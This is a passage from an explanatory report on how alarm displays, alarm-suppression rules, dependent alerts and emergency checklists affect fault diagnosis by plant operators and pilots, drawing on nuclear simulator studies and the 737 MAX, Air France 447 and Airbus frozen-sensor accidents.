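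The researchers trained every operator to use the same strategy, which was to choose an area that needed attention, show only its alarms, study the pattern, record an answer, and then acknowledge that area's alarms together. Operators who followed the strategy more closely had higher response scores. The strategy helped more with the time-based panels than with the traditional display, and using the strategy with those panels produced the best results.

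The effects of the display and the strategy are hard to separate because the researchers didn't control who used the strategy. They taught it to all 45 operators, but many went back to their old habit of working from a single full list. The strategy may have raised the scores of the operators who used it, or those who were better at reading alarms may have adopted it more quickly and would have scored higher anyway. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to assign the strategy at random among people using the same display.

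The trial can't isolate the effect of grouping either, because all three displays, including the traditional one, let the operator narrow the list to one equipment area. The strategy consisted largely of using that feature, so the trial compared different ways of drawing the overview, and operators who used grouping with operators who didn't. The extra benefit with the time-based panels suggests that the way the overview is drawn matters to operators who look at it. Chemical Processing notes that for operators who ignored the panels, all three designs amounted to the same list.

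Some operators who dropped the strategy believed they were doing better without it. They were aware of fewer alarms, so they didn't know what they were missing, and the training gave them no feedback on their scores. In the same project, the researchers installed the time-based display in a control room for three months and let operators choose whether to use it. All the operators at one console used it, as did half of those at the other, and they asked to keep it afterwards. They also said it helped them connect groups of alarms with particular equipment. It's encouraging that operators wanted the display in their daily work, but their impressions are poor evidence of accuracy if they can feel they're doing better while noticing fewer alarms. The researchers also had some stake in the outcome, since Laberge worked for Honeywell, whose control platform includes the display that Sasol then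 adopted.

### Rules for hiding alarms

Grouping leaves all the alarms in the system, whereas processing rules determine which ones an operator needs to see. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report divides these rules into four kinds: those for nuisance alarms, which have no operational importance; those for redundant alarms, which are true but add nothing new; those that compare one alarm's significance with another's; and those that generate new alarms from the pattern of existing ones. The following table applies some of these rules to the cooling plant.

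| Rule | What it does | Possible result in the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Status separation (nuisance) | Keeps messages that need no action off the alarm display | Removes "standby pump available" |
| System state (nuisance) | Drops alarms from equipment that is not running | Removes "low flow" once the pump has stopped, and "sensor B faulty" if the designer counts the sensor as part of the stopped loop |
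| Cause and effect (redundant) | Shows the cause and hides its consequences | Keeps "pump stopped" and removes "low flow" |
| Relative significance | Hides minor alarms during a major disturbance | Removes "sensor B faulty", which is minor compared with a loss of cooling |
| Event pattern (generation) | Recognises a stored pattern of alarms and names the likely first event | Names the power supply if the designer stored that pattern, or the pump if not |
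| Missing event (generation) | Raises an alarm when something expected does not happen | Adds "standby pump did not start" |

A rule can be correct about an alarm's urgency and still remove the evidence an operator needs to tell two faults apart. In the table, two reasonable rules could remove the sensor alarm even with the software working correctly. Rules that generate alarms, by contrast, can point the operator to something easy to overlook, such as a pump that failed to start, but they add to an already overcrowded display.

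Designers also have to decide what happens to the alarms a rule picks out. The software can filter them out completely, suppress them until someone asks for them, or keep them in view on a separate low-priority list. The third option is called dynamic prioritisation, because an alarm's priority changes with the state of the plant. It hides nothing, but the second list may distract the operator, who may also read it by mistake. Suppression avoids the distraction, but retrieving an alarm takes extra work, and the operator needs some reason to look for it.

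### Early tests of hiding alarms

Marshall (1982) provides the most direct evidence that hiding alarms can improve diagnosis. The study tested HALO (Handling Alarms with Logic), a system developed by the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research centre in Norway. Students with no plant experience learned the system and then identified disturbances in a simulated reactor from alarm lists. Filtering the lists made their diagnoses more accurate for only some disturbances and did not make them faster. Adding an overview display to the filtered list made no further difference. The alarms were on static screens, so the students never had to follow a fault as it developed.

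Professional crews on a moving simulator didn't show the same benefit. In the study by Baker and colleagues, the filter removed about half the alarms, but the seven crews showed no significant difference in diagnosis. Crews detected 81% of events that happened early in a scenario but only 51% of those that happened late, and none of the three display systems prevented the drop. A filter ought to help with late events, because they arrive among the alarms from earlier ones. The students may have gained more because they lacked the experience to know which alarms to ignore.

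Fujita (1988, 1989) found that colouring alarms by priority helped crews respond to a second fault but not diagnose the first. Nine crews of three experienced operators used either an ordinary alarm system or one that showed failures needing action in red, cautions in yellow and status in green. Fujita measured diagnosis by how long crews took to identify what had started each event, and found no difference between the systems. With the coloured system, crews detected a second malfunction sooner in three of four scenarios and took control action sooner in two of four. Fujita concluded that the system reduced "mental fixation" on the first event. That is reasonable, but the crews may just have found the new red alarms easier to see.

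The study by Fink and colleagues suggests that the choice of alarms to hide matters more than the number. When the software suppressed the alarms that normally follow a reactor and turbine trip, operators missed half as many "maverick" alarms (those that don't usually occur during a trip) as they did with a typical tile display. The operators only had to notice the maverick alarms, not explain them. Still, an alarm of this kind is often the one that shows that a diagnosis is wrong. In the cooling plant, "sensor B faulty" is the maverick alarm. One operator still objected to the suppression because the timing of the normal alarms helps a crew understand what the plant is doing.

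A survey by Gertman and colleagues (1986) found that a typical industry aim for alarm processing was to halve the number of alarms. Baker's filter met that target without improving diagnosis. Hiding any two of the four alarms in the cooling plant would also meet it, but if one of them were the sensor alarm, the operator could not tell the faults apart.

### The Halden experiment

Many of these studies changed the display and the processing together, so their results don't show which one made the difference. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission commissioned an experiment at Halden to vary them separately. The participants were 12 professional operators from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland, with about ten years of control room experience on average. They worked in six crews of two, with one operator responsible for the reactor and the other for the turbine. The crews used a full-scope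 simulator that behaved like their own plant.

Each crew went through 16 disturbances, each lasting 30 to 45 minutes. Specialists had rated eight as simple, such as a turbine trip, and eight as complex, such as a broken tube in a steam generator or oil in the compressed-air system. The researchers switched off the simulator's own fault detection aids, so the crews had to diagnose the faults themselves.

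The tile display showed about 1,400 alarms across eight screens. The mixed display kept tiles for the key alarms and put the rest in message lists. The third display combined message lists with alarms inside the process diagrams. Removing nuisance alarms cut the total by about 50%, and removing redundant alarms as well cut it by about 75%. These were the eight combinations that the crews used, each in one simple and one complex disturbance:

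| Display | No alarms removed | Nuisance alarms removed | Nuisance and redundant alarms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles | Tested | Tested with suppression | Not tested |
| Tiles and lists | Tested | Tested with suppression and with a low-priority list | Tested with suppression and with a low-priority list |
| Lists and diagrams | Not tested | Tested with suppression | Not tested |

The researchers left out one common design, a display made up only of message lists, because earlier work had convinced them that it was unacceptable with so many alarms. They also gave every crew a supplementary list of alarms in time order, so crews could recover the sequence of events in all eight conditions. Because the experiment compared only good designs, it can't show how much worse a crew would do with the kind of scrolling list that many plants have.

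None of the scores measured correct diagnosis separately. A plant score compared five readings in each scenario with their values in an ideal run. For a task score, an expert watched the crew and ticked off items that specialists had listed in advance, such as noticing an alarm, checking a reading or taking actions in the right order. The researchers also stopped each scenario three times, blanked the screens and asked the operators about the past, present and likely future state of the plant. Questionnaires measured workload. A crew with the wrong diagnosis would probably lose points on the task score by missing some of the listed actions. But a crew could also earn many of those points by responding competently to symptoms without identifying their cause.

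All the crews detected the disturbances and handled them effectively. The display, the amount of processing and the method of hiding alarms had no significant effect on the plant score. The display and the amount of processing did affect the task score, but the effect depended on how complex the disturbance was. Answers about the state of the plant differed between designs only in ways that depended on when the researchers asked. The researchers ran many tests and counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, rather than the usual 5%. They warned that some of the effects would be spurious.

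The operators also rated how difficult it was to find the root cause, including how far the first event masked other symptoms or prevented them from getting feedback about a diagnosis. These ratings relate more closely to diagnosis than the other results do, and they were among the few that varied with alarm design. They are opinions about difficulty, and an operator can find a fault hard to diagnose and still get it right. But they are a reason not to conclude from the other scores that the display made no difference.

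### Good designs or too few crews?

The researchers believed the small effects were real. They argued that the alarm systems were all well designed, that the control room offered plenty of other information, and that skilled operators changed their methods to make up for a display's weaknesses. The operators' switch from overloaded message lists to tiles fits this account. One operator also said that once he recognised a disturbance, he stopped using the alarm system and worked from the process diagrams. If crews usually recognise a fault before the flood of alarms builds up, hiding three-quarters of the later alarms will not help them much in diagnosing it.

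Before accepting this explanation, the researchers considered whether confounded conditions, unsuitable scenarios or inadequate measures could have masked larger effects, and rejected all three. They didn't consider the number of crews, which is the most obvious alternative explanation.

If each crew were equally likely to do better with either display, at least five of the six crews would do better with the same one about 22% of the time by chance. In a test that only counted crews, a five-to-one result would therefore have missed even the study's loose 10% threshold, and only a result with all six crews in agreement would have met it.

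The researchers used analysis of variance, which can detect more than a count can because it also takes account of the size of each difference. Even so, when comparing two designs across six crews, it has an 80% chance of finding a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation (how much the difference typically varies from crew to crew). If that standard deviation were 10 points on a 100-point scale, the better display would have to raise scores by about 12 points to have that chance of being detected. The analysis would miss an eight-point improvement, which psychologists would conventionally call large, about half the time.

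The experiment was an even weaker test for serious mistakes. The expert observer saw no deficiencies in performance, so the crews may have misdiagnosed nothing in the 96 trials. But each of the eight designs had only 12 trials. A design that led crews to the wrong fault in one trial out of five would still have about a 7% chance of producing 12 correct diagnoses. The data therefore could not have ruled out an alarmingly high rate of misdiagnosis.

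The small number of crews and the operators' ability to adapt could both have contributed to this result. If the researchers' explanation is right, alarm design should matter more where operators have fewer other sources of information. The researchers proposed testing crews with only an alarm system, testing them with none, and repeating part of the experiment in a conventional control room, where there are fewer such sources. The existing results support only the claim that experienced crews in a modern control room can cope with several good alarm displays. They don't show that the choice of display has no effect on diagnosis, and they are even weaker evidence about a refinery like Milford Haven, where the other screens gave no overview.

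### What the operators thought of the hidden alarms

Ten of the 12 Halden operators ranked the greatest reduction in alarms first, and all 12 ranked no reduction last. Eight preferred the mixture of tiles and lists. Ten preferred suppression to a separate low-priority list, as long as they could call up the suppressed alarms. After a reactor trip, for example, they used many routine alarms to confirm that the expected events had happened.

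Several operators also worried that the strongest processing might remove something important, and one said he preferred it only if the logic was 100% correct. The operators didn't want to be able to change the amount of processing during a shift, because a colleague might not know which setting was on. An operator who believes the screen shows all the alarms will take a missing alarm as evidence that nothing is wrong there, when the software may have hidden it.

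According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report, the operators identified no important information among the alarms that the rules had removed. This is evidence that the rules were sensible, because the crews had seen those alarms on low-priority lists in some trials. But this evidence depends on the operators having read the lists and recognised what mattered, and they considered the lists distracting and of little use. A person's current diagnosis also affects which alarms seem important. In the cooling plant, an operator who had already blamed the motor could read "sensor B faulty" on the low-priority list and agree that it belonged there.

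## Why are operators misled when one failure sets off many alerts?

In the cooling plant, the dead power supply caused all four alarms, but only the sensor alarm helped to identify it. The screen does not show that difference. It may also look much the same when several sensors fail together or when two unrelated faults happen at once.

| What has happened | In the cooling plant | Likely mistake |
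|---|---|---|
| One fault sets off many dependent alerts | The pump stops, then low flow and high temperature follow | Counting the consequences as extra proof, or treating each one as a separate problem |
| One cause disables several sensors meant to check each other | Scale builds up on two of three temperature sensors, so both read low | Trusting the two that agree and rejecting the third, which is right |
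| Two separate faults happen close together | The pump motor burns out on a day when sensor B also fails | Looking for one cause that explains both |

### Counting one reading three times

Suppose sensor A drives three alarms: high temperature, rapid temperature rise and water close to boiling. The operator initially puts the chance that the water is overheating at one in five, or odds of 1 to 4. The sensor sometimes drifts, so each alarm is only three times as likely when the water is overheating as when it isn't. An operator who treats the alarms as independent multiplies the odds by three for each alarm.

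Counted as independent: 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4, or a probability of 87%

But suppose any reading high enough to trigger one of these alarms triggers all three, whether the water is hot or the sensor has drifted. Once the first alarm is on, the other two are certain to follow in either case, so each of those two has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Counted as one reading: 1/4 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3/4, or a probability of 43%

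The operator should still think it slightly more likely than not that the water is fine, but double counting makes overheating look almost seven times as likely as not.

Many alerts are only partly independent of one another. Suppose water has a 20% chance of overheating, and each of three alarms comes on 60% of the time when it is overheating and 20% of the time when it isn't. The second and third alarms each have a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise respond independently. Once the first alarm is on, each of the others has an 80% chance of coming on if the water is overheating and a 60% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for each later alarm therefore drops from 3 to 4/3, and the probability of overheating when all three are on is 57%. Even though the later alarms are copies only half the time, they lose most of their apparent value as confirmation.

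One alarm from sensor A and one from a separate, equally reliable sensor would together raise the probability to 69%, which no number of repeats from sensor A could do. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to know which alarms share a source.

An experiment can test for double counting by showing people the same alarms from one sensor and from three, then comparing how confident they are. Accident investigations can show how many alerts one bad reading produced and what the crew did next, but they don't include this comparison.

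### One bad sensor and three crews

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) traces the crews' alerts in two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes to one wrong reading on each flight. A Lion Air aircraft crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

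The false high reading came from the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also lowered the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, and the mismatch with the first officer's readings triggered two more alerts, IAS DISAGREE (for indicated airspeed) and ALT DISAGREE.

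A captain who looked only at the left-hand instruments would have seen a low airspeed and felt a stall warning. Both suggest that the aircraft is flying too slowly, but the same sensor had corrupted both, so the airspeed reading did little to confirm the warning. The alerts made it easy to count one fault as two pieces of evidence, but the NTSB does not report that either captain believed the aircraft was stalling, so double counting is not an established explanation of what the pilots did.

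The two disagreement alerts were better evidence because they showed that one side was wrong, though not which one. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*, a consultancy's summary of a French investigation, reports that on an older 737 the airspeed alert appears when the two sides differ by more than 5 knots for at least five seconds. The alert is the same whichever side is at fault. Lion Air's first officer sensibly sought a third reading by asking air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. However, a controller's altitude figure normally comes from the aircraft's own instruments, so it may repeat the reading in doubt.

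The same sensor also activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack is too high. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS started again five seconds later. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise repeated nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the tail keeps moving without a command. Under the procedure for that fault, pilots cut off the electric trim motor and adjust the tail by hand.

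Three crews faced this problem, because the Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with different pilots.

| Flight | Left sensor compared with right | Response to the nose-down movement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | About 20° higher | Countered it several times, cut off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and cut it off again | Landed after flying with manual trim |
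| Lion Air 610 | About 20° higher | Countered it more than 20 times in six minutes, but not fully towards the end | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° higher | Countered it twice, then apparently cut off the electric trim, which seems to have been on again shortly before impact | Crashed |

Because of one bad sensor, the crew that landed worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and a runaway stabiliser. The crew of Qantas flight 32 faced many more in 2010 after an engine burst. A crew may divide the alerts from one failure into several problems and have to decide which to treat first. This is almost the reverse of double counting, in which a crew combines the alerts into too much support for one diagnosis.

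The captain of that flight also tested his diagnosis by turning the electric trim back on. The problem returned almost at once, which was strong evidence of where the nose-down movement came from but didn't identify the sensor. After landing, he told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a light for differential pressure in the control-feel system. None of their names refers to angle of attack, so dependent alerts can also complicate the work of the people who repair the aircraft.

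### The alerts missing from the simulator

Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, but without the alerts that accompanied it on these flights. Boeing moved the stabiliser in an engineering simulator at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier control forces and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests examined the response to the movement regardless of its cause. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots had no stick shaker or disagreement alerts.

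The simulator therefore gave the test pilots a much easier problem to diagnose. Nearly everything they noticed pointed to the stabiliser, whereas on the real flights the stick shaker and the instrument disagreements began before the first nose-down movement. Boeing had classified the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would respond promptly and correctly. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect that response.

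The documents and the simulator set-up support this criticism of the tests well. The evidence that the extra alerts delayed the pilots is weaker, because the three flights differed in the size of the sensor error, who was on board and what they knew. In November 2018, after the first accident, the FAA ordered a revision to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told crews to leave the trim cut off. A direct test would give one group of pilots the stabiliser movement alone and another group the same movement with all the alerts.

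The Ethiopian case also isn't a clear example of misdiagnosis, because the crew had probably recognised a trim problem. They discussed the cutoff switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. They still struggled to recover because the fault had left the aircraft trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling to hold it level.

The design of MCAS also caused these accidents. A reading from one sensor could activate it, and it could repeatedly move the tail against the pilots' corrections. Clearer alerts might have helped the crews find the right procedure sooner, but they would not have stopped MCAS from acting on a false reading.

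### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed, on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying over the Atlantic. This one cause set off a long series of alerts. French investigators concluded, as the NTSB recounts, that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blocked probes from the successive failure messages or connect the messages with the right procedure.

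Several of the aircraft's systems had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but their messages described only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and a change to a flight-control mode with fewer protections. The pilots received no message that the computers had rejected the speed measurements. The display also sorted messages by priority, so they replaced one another quickly while the crew tried to read them.

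The two co-pilots realised that they had lost their speed information, but they didn't apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed and later failed to recognise that the aircraft had stalled. A message naming the probes might have led them to the procedure, but it is much less certain that it would have helped them recognise the stall.

By then the stall warning was misleading too. It needed valid angle-of-attack readings, and the system treated those as invalid whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Pulling the nose up could silence it, and a pilot could wrongly take that silence as a sign of recovery.

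The French investigators recommended that Europe's aviation regulator study a dedicated warning for cases where monitoring software has already detected the problem. The NTSB's report lists the response as "partially adequate" and the recommendation as closed by February 2019.

### When sensors agree and are wrong

Redundant sensors can also fail without giving the crew an obvious alert. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The airline was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew were checking its systems in flight.

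Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft with water without properly protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, whose account follows the official French report, water inside two of the three sensors froze soon after the aircraft reached about 32,000 feet. The sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees. Both values were normal for cruising flight and nearly matched, so comparing them would have suggested that the sensors were working.

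The crew then decided to demonstrate the protections that stop an A320 from stalling. The guidance for this check set a minimum height of about 10,000 feet, but they began it at about 4,000. The captain slowed the aircraft and pulled back on the stick, expecting the software to intervene. David and Sartorius (2011), two of the French investigators, explain in *Hands across the sea* that the frozen sensors had disabled the protections and caused the pilots' displays to show the wrong limiting speeds. The displays and the protections depended on the same two sensors, although they seemed to be separate safeguards.

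The third sensor still worked and triggered a stall warning at 99 knots. The captain added thrust and lowered the nose, but the automatic trim had moved the tail fully nose-up during the deceleration. The aircraft's violent movements then made its air data diverge. The flight-control software treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and switched to a mode without automatic trim. A message to trim by hand appeared, but the captain did not do so. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

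The programme of checks also listed speeds for the test, which gave the crew evidence that the ice could not affect. According to the French findings reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, the crew did not take those speeds into account, and so did not stop the demonstration before the stall. The investigators also cited the low height, the improvised test and the handling of the trim. The crew never knew that the sensors had frozen, so this was mainly a failure of detection. If they had noticed that the displayed speeds were wrong, they would still have had to find out why.

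### Outvoting the working sensor

On another Airbus, the flight-control computers rejected the only angle-of-attack sensor that was working correctly. The A321 left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board, and two of its three sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees during the climb. The *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, describes how the computers averaged the three sensors' readings and rejected the data unit of any sensor that differed too much from the average. As long as the computers accepted the first two, they used only those two in later calculations.

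The stall protection takes over at a lower angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 accelerated, that angle dropped to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection activated and pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was not stalling. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The commander pulled the stick fully back, stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet and then had to keep pulling to hold that height.

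About a minute after the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers rejected the third sensor's data unit because its reading differed from the other two. The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook. They exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground and reported a fault message that named the third sensor. The technicians suggested looking up the three angle-of-attack readings and, if necessary, switching off the third data unit. The crew switched it off at 08:36, saw no change and turned it back on.

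At 08:52, after reviewing the readings, the technicians wrote that the first two sensors might be frozen. The crew switched off the second data unit at 08:59, about 55 minutes after the co-pilot had disengaged the autopilot. This put the controls into a mode without stall protection, and the commander no longer had to pull back.

The fault message correctly reported that the third sensor disagreed with the other two, but it was misleading as a diagnosis because the third sensor was the only one that worked. An automatic message containing all three readings had already been sent to the maintenance organisation at 08:11, so the evidence for a better diagnosis was available long before anyone used it. The crew and technicians recovered well from the first attempt. When it changed nothing, they took that as evidence against it, reversed it and looked at the readings again.

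Voting among sensors can fail because their readings may not be independent, which is also why counting one reading three times adds no evidence. In an invented example, each sensor goes wrong on its own on one flight in 10,000. If failures were independent, a given pair would go wrong together on one flight in 100 million. When the first two sensors agree and the third differs, the odds would be 10,000 to 1 that the third is faulty. But if ice freezes the first two together on one flight in 50,000, the odds drop to 5 to 1, and the vote rejects the right sensor in one such case out of six. Even a rare shared cause can therefore lead to far more wrong votes than separate failures that happen to coincide.

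Which sensor is likely to be right also depends on the aircraft's recent history. If workers have just hosed down unprotected sensors, the one that disagrees with the others may well be correct. The flight-control computers had no such information, although a maintenance crew might have it.

### When there really are two faults

An operator who has learned to look for one cause behind many alarms can apply the lesson too widely. In the cooling plant, the sensor alarm was strong evidence of a dead power supply because sensor B so rarely failed by itself. Suppose instead that sensor B has a loose connection, which sets off its alarm 5% of the time. The alarm then multiplies the odds of a dead supply by 20 instead of 1,000, from 1:10 to 2:1, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the operator is facing two separate faults.

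If the loose connection sets off the alarm 20% of the time, two separate faults become twice as likely as one dead supply. The operator should then check the motor first, even though a single cause is still the simpler explanation. The maintenance log is more useful here than the alarm screen because only the log shows how often sensor B fails by itself.

Software can make the same mistake when it groups alerts. In the network example, if one copy of the service also has the wrong database password, its alert joins the group even though the password fault is unrelated to the network break. The engineer may notice the second fault only after repairing the network, when one alert remains. Checking whether every alert clears after a repair is an easy way to test whether they all had the same cause.

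Crews can also miss a later fault because they are busy with an earlier one. Fujita's coloured alarms seemed to reduce this problem. In these cases, crews fail to notice the second fault rather than misjudge its cause. Researchers need to set the odds themselves to test whether people favour a single cause when two are more likely, because nobody can say exactly how likely each explanation was in a real accident.

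### What investigators know that crews did not

An investigator works back from the crash to the sensor, while a crew has to work out what the alerts mean. Once someone knows the answer, the clues that point to it are easier to pick out and the others are easier to ignore. This affects what counts as a misdiagnosis, because the term requires that evidence for the right fault was available. The A321's three readings look decisive to anyone who knows that two sensors had frozen, but at the time the technicians also had a fault message that pointed to the third.

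The evidence is weakest for claims about what pilots were thinking. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, Sumwalt (2019), then chairman of the NTSB, told the US Senate that the pilots were uncertain how to prioritise and respond to the alerts. That is a reasonable inference from the recordings, but the crews died, so nobody could interview them. The NTSB's report also relied on the preliminary accident reports for its account of the flights.

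Hindsight affects other findings much less. Flight recorders show when the stick shaker began and how far apart the sensor readings were. Engineers can trace an alert to its source, and Boeing's records show which alerts it left out of its tests. These facts establish that one fault produced many signs and that nobody had tested the combination on pilots, but they don't establish how often pilots in general would choose the wrong explanation.

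Investigators can reduce the problem by studying similar flights that ended safely. The Air France investigators looked at earlier losses of airspeed information and found that other crews had also failed to apply the procedure or had thought the stall warning was false. These difficulties didn't usually lead to a crash. The earlier Lion Air flight and the A321 incident are also useful because they ended safely and their crews could explain what they had done. But these are only the cases that came to investigators' attention, so they can't be used to estimate how often crews misdiagnose failures.

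### Rules for several alerts at once

Besides ranking warnings and cautions, the FAA's alerting rule, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires alerts to be easy to detect and understand in all foreseeable conditions, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided". A designer could make each alert clear and still leave the crew to work out which fault caused them all. The passages of the rule that the NTSB quotes do not explicitly require the aircraft to identify that fault.

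In 1996, the FAA's human factors team wrote that the variety of secondary warnings on some aircraft could make the primary failure hard to identify, and called for better diagnostic tools. A joint FAA and industry study in 2002 found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a given design. When Boeing assessed MCAS, FAA guidance still let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond appropriately.

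In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Three dealt with existing assumptions. The NTSB wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to consider how every possible alert could affect pilots' responses, and it wanted the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem. In two more, it asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions and then write those methods into its certification rules. In the last two, it asked for design standards for diagnostic tools that make failures clearer and help pilots prioritise, and then for a requirement to install those tools. Sumwalt told the Senate that Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air accident, published in October 2019, repeated all seven recommendations.

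Better tests should be easier to develop than better diagnostic tools, because a manufacturer can add the missing alerts to a simulator session. A diagnostic tool that relies on two frozen sensors will present the wrong fault as certain, and its single clear message may be more persuasive than a confusing set of alerts. One remedy is to improve the checks on the sensors. An airworthiness directive published by the US Department of Transportation requires certain A319, A320 and A321 aircraft to have new flight-control computers that better detect blocked angle-of-attack sensors, including several blocked at once.

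Another remedy is to give the crew an action that works without a full diagnosis. In December 2014, a month after the A321 incident, Airbus told crews facing the same uncommanded nose-down movement to switch off two of the three air data units. European regulators made the procedure mandatory the next day. The procedure removes the faulty protection without the pilots having to work out which sensors have frozen, but they still have to recognise when to use it.

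## How can a checklist lead a crew to treat the wrong fault?

Airbus's procedure for frozen sensors lets pilots skip part of the diagnosis, but most emergency checklists do not. A crew that opens one titled "engine fire" has accepted that the engine is on fire, and the steps are written on the assumption that this is correct.

Pilots use normal checklists on every flight, for example to confirm that the flaps are set before take-off. For faults and emergencies they have non-normal checklists, on paper in a quick reference handbook or on a screen. An electronic checklist can track completed steps, and on some aircraft it opens when an alert comes on.

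### From alert to title to action

Designers typically give a checklist the same name as the alert it goes with, so that crews can find it quickly. In *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, a study from NASA's Ames Research Center, Burian counts automatic links between alerts and checklists as a distinct advantage of electronic checklists over paper ones. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* argues for the idea behind such systems, that the computer should either correct a fault or identify it for the crew.

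However, many alerts identify only a symptom. Burian gives the example of a low oil pressure alert, which easily leads crews to the Low Oil Pressure checklist. Sometimes the oil pressure is low because the engine has stopped, and the crew needs the checklist for losing an engine. The alert is correct, but the checklist with the same title leads the crew to treat the symptom as the fault. Observers have often seen this mistake in simulator training.

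The crew could avoid the mistake by checking the engine's speed, which would fall if the engine had stopped. As an invented example, suppose this check takes five seconds, the engine has stopped in one out of five such alerts, and following the wrong checklist wastes two minutes. Always going straight to the checklist would waste an average of 24 seconds per alert, so the check is worthwhile even though the crew's first guess is usually right. The benefit would be much greater if a step in the wrong checklist could do harm.

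Burian found that checklists rarely include the information a crew needs to tell similar faults apart. Instructors at several airlines reported that crews commonly misdiagnose problems with the panels on the front edge of the wing. For example, when the panels were in different positions on the two wings, crews chose the checklist for panels that weren't moving properly. Burian suggested that checklists should list further signs for crews to look for to confirm they have the right one. One large aircraft manufacturer was already adding such information to some of its checklists.

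A checklist also affects which evidence a crew looks at next. Suppose the cooling plant has a checklist titled "pump stopped" with these steps: check the motor's circuit breaker, press the start button, start the standby pump and call a mechanic. These steps are sensible, but none gives the operator a reason to read the sensor alarm. If the standby pump has its own power supply, the flow returns, the water cools and the operator completes the checklist. The operator may take this as confirmation that the motor had failed, but the standby pump would also have restored the flow if the main pump had lost power.

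Some actions also remove evidence. Shutting down an engine lowers its speed and oil pressure whether or not it was damaged. If the crew has shut down the wrong engine, the low readings may seem to support the choice.

### Relying on the checklist instead of the aircraft

NASA researchers Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, tested how much of the checking an electronic checklist should do. They compared a paper checklist with two electronic versions in a flight simulator, where twelve crews from a large airline flew a routine trip of four short flights. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, while the other marked items as complete automatically. Degani and Palmer reported evidence that a checklist that fully duplicates the crew's monitoring may have a drawback.

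In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied how checklists affect crews' decisions during an engine shutdown in a simulated flight. They compared two types of electronic checklist with paper, and crews who worked from memory with crews who worked from the checklist. They concluded that making a procedure more automatic discourages crews from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors. Memorised steps can have this effect, and so can electronic checklists that encourage a crew to rely on the checklist's indication of a system's state instead of looking at the system itself.

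With a paper checklist, a pilot who reads "fuel lever off" has to look at the lever, and may then notice that the other engine's temperature is too high. If an electronic checklist has already turned the item green, the pilot has less reason to look. Even if the software correctly marks the item, the pilot may lose a chance to discover that the crew is shutting down the wrong engine.

This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. The two papers probably describe the same simulation, since they share two authors and both compare two electronic checklists with paper. If so, and if each crew used only one type of checklist, an even split of twelve crews would put four in each group. Suppose four of the eight crews in the automatic group and one other group chose the wrong engine. Even if the type of checklist made no difference, at least three of those four errors would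 fall in the automatic group about 24% of the time. A crew that gathers less information may also reach the right diagnosis, so a drop in information gathering shows only a greater risk of misdiagnosis. Later experiments with false engine-fire messages tested more directly whether pilots accept a wrong cue.

### Acting from memory

For a few urgent conditions, airlines have pilots memorise the first steps and confirm them afterwards from the checklist. This should save time, but in a 2005 study by Au, which Burian cites, pilots made many errors in recalling these steps even when they weren't under stress.

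Working from memory can also slow an emergency descent, in which a crew has to reach a safe altitude quickly. *Line pilot performance of memory items* describes an earlier study in which crews who used the checklist took longer to complete the steps but reached the safe altitude sooner. Those who worked from memory sometimes forgot the speedbrake, which increases drag and lets the aircraft descend faster.

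The pilots in these studies knew which emergency they faced, so their errors were not misdiagnoses. Diagnosis is at risk, though, because the crew acts before opening the checklist. They then read it to confirm that they completed the right steps for the fault they chose, and they may have no reason to reconsider that choice.

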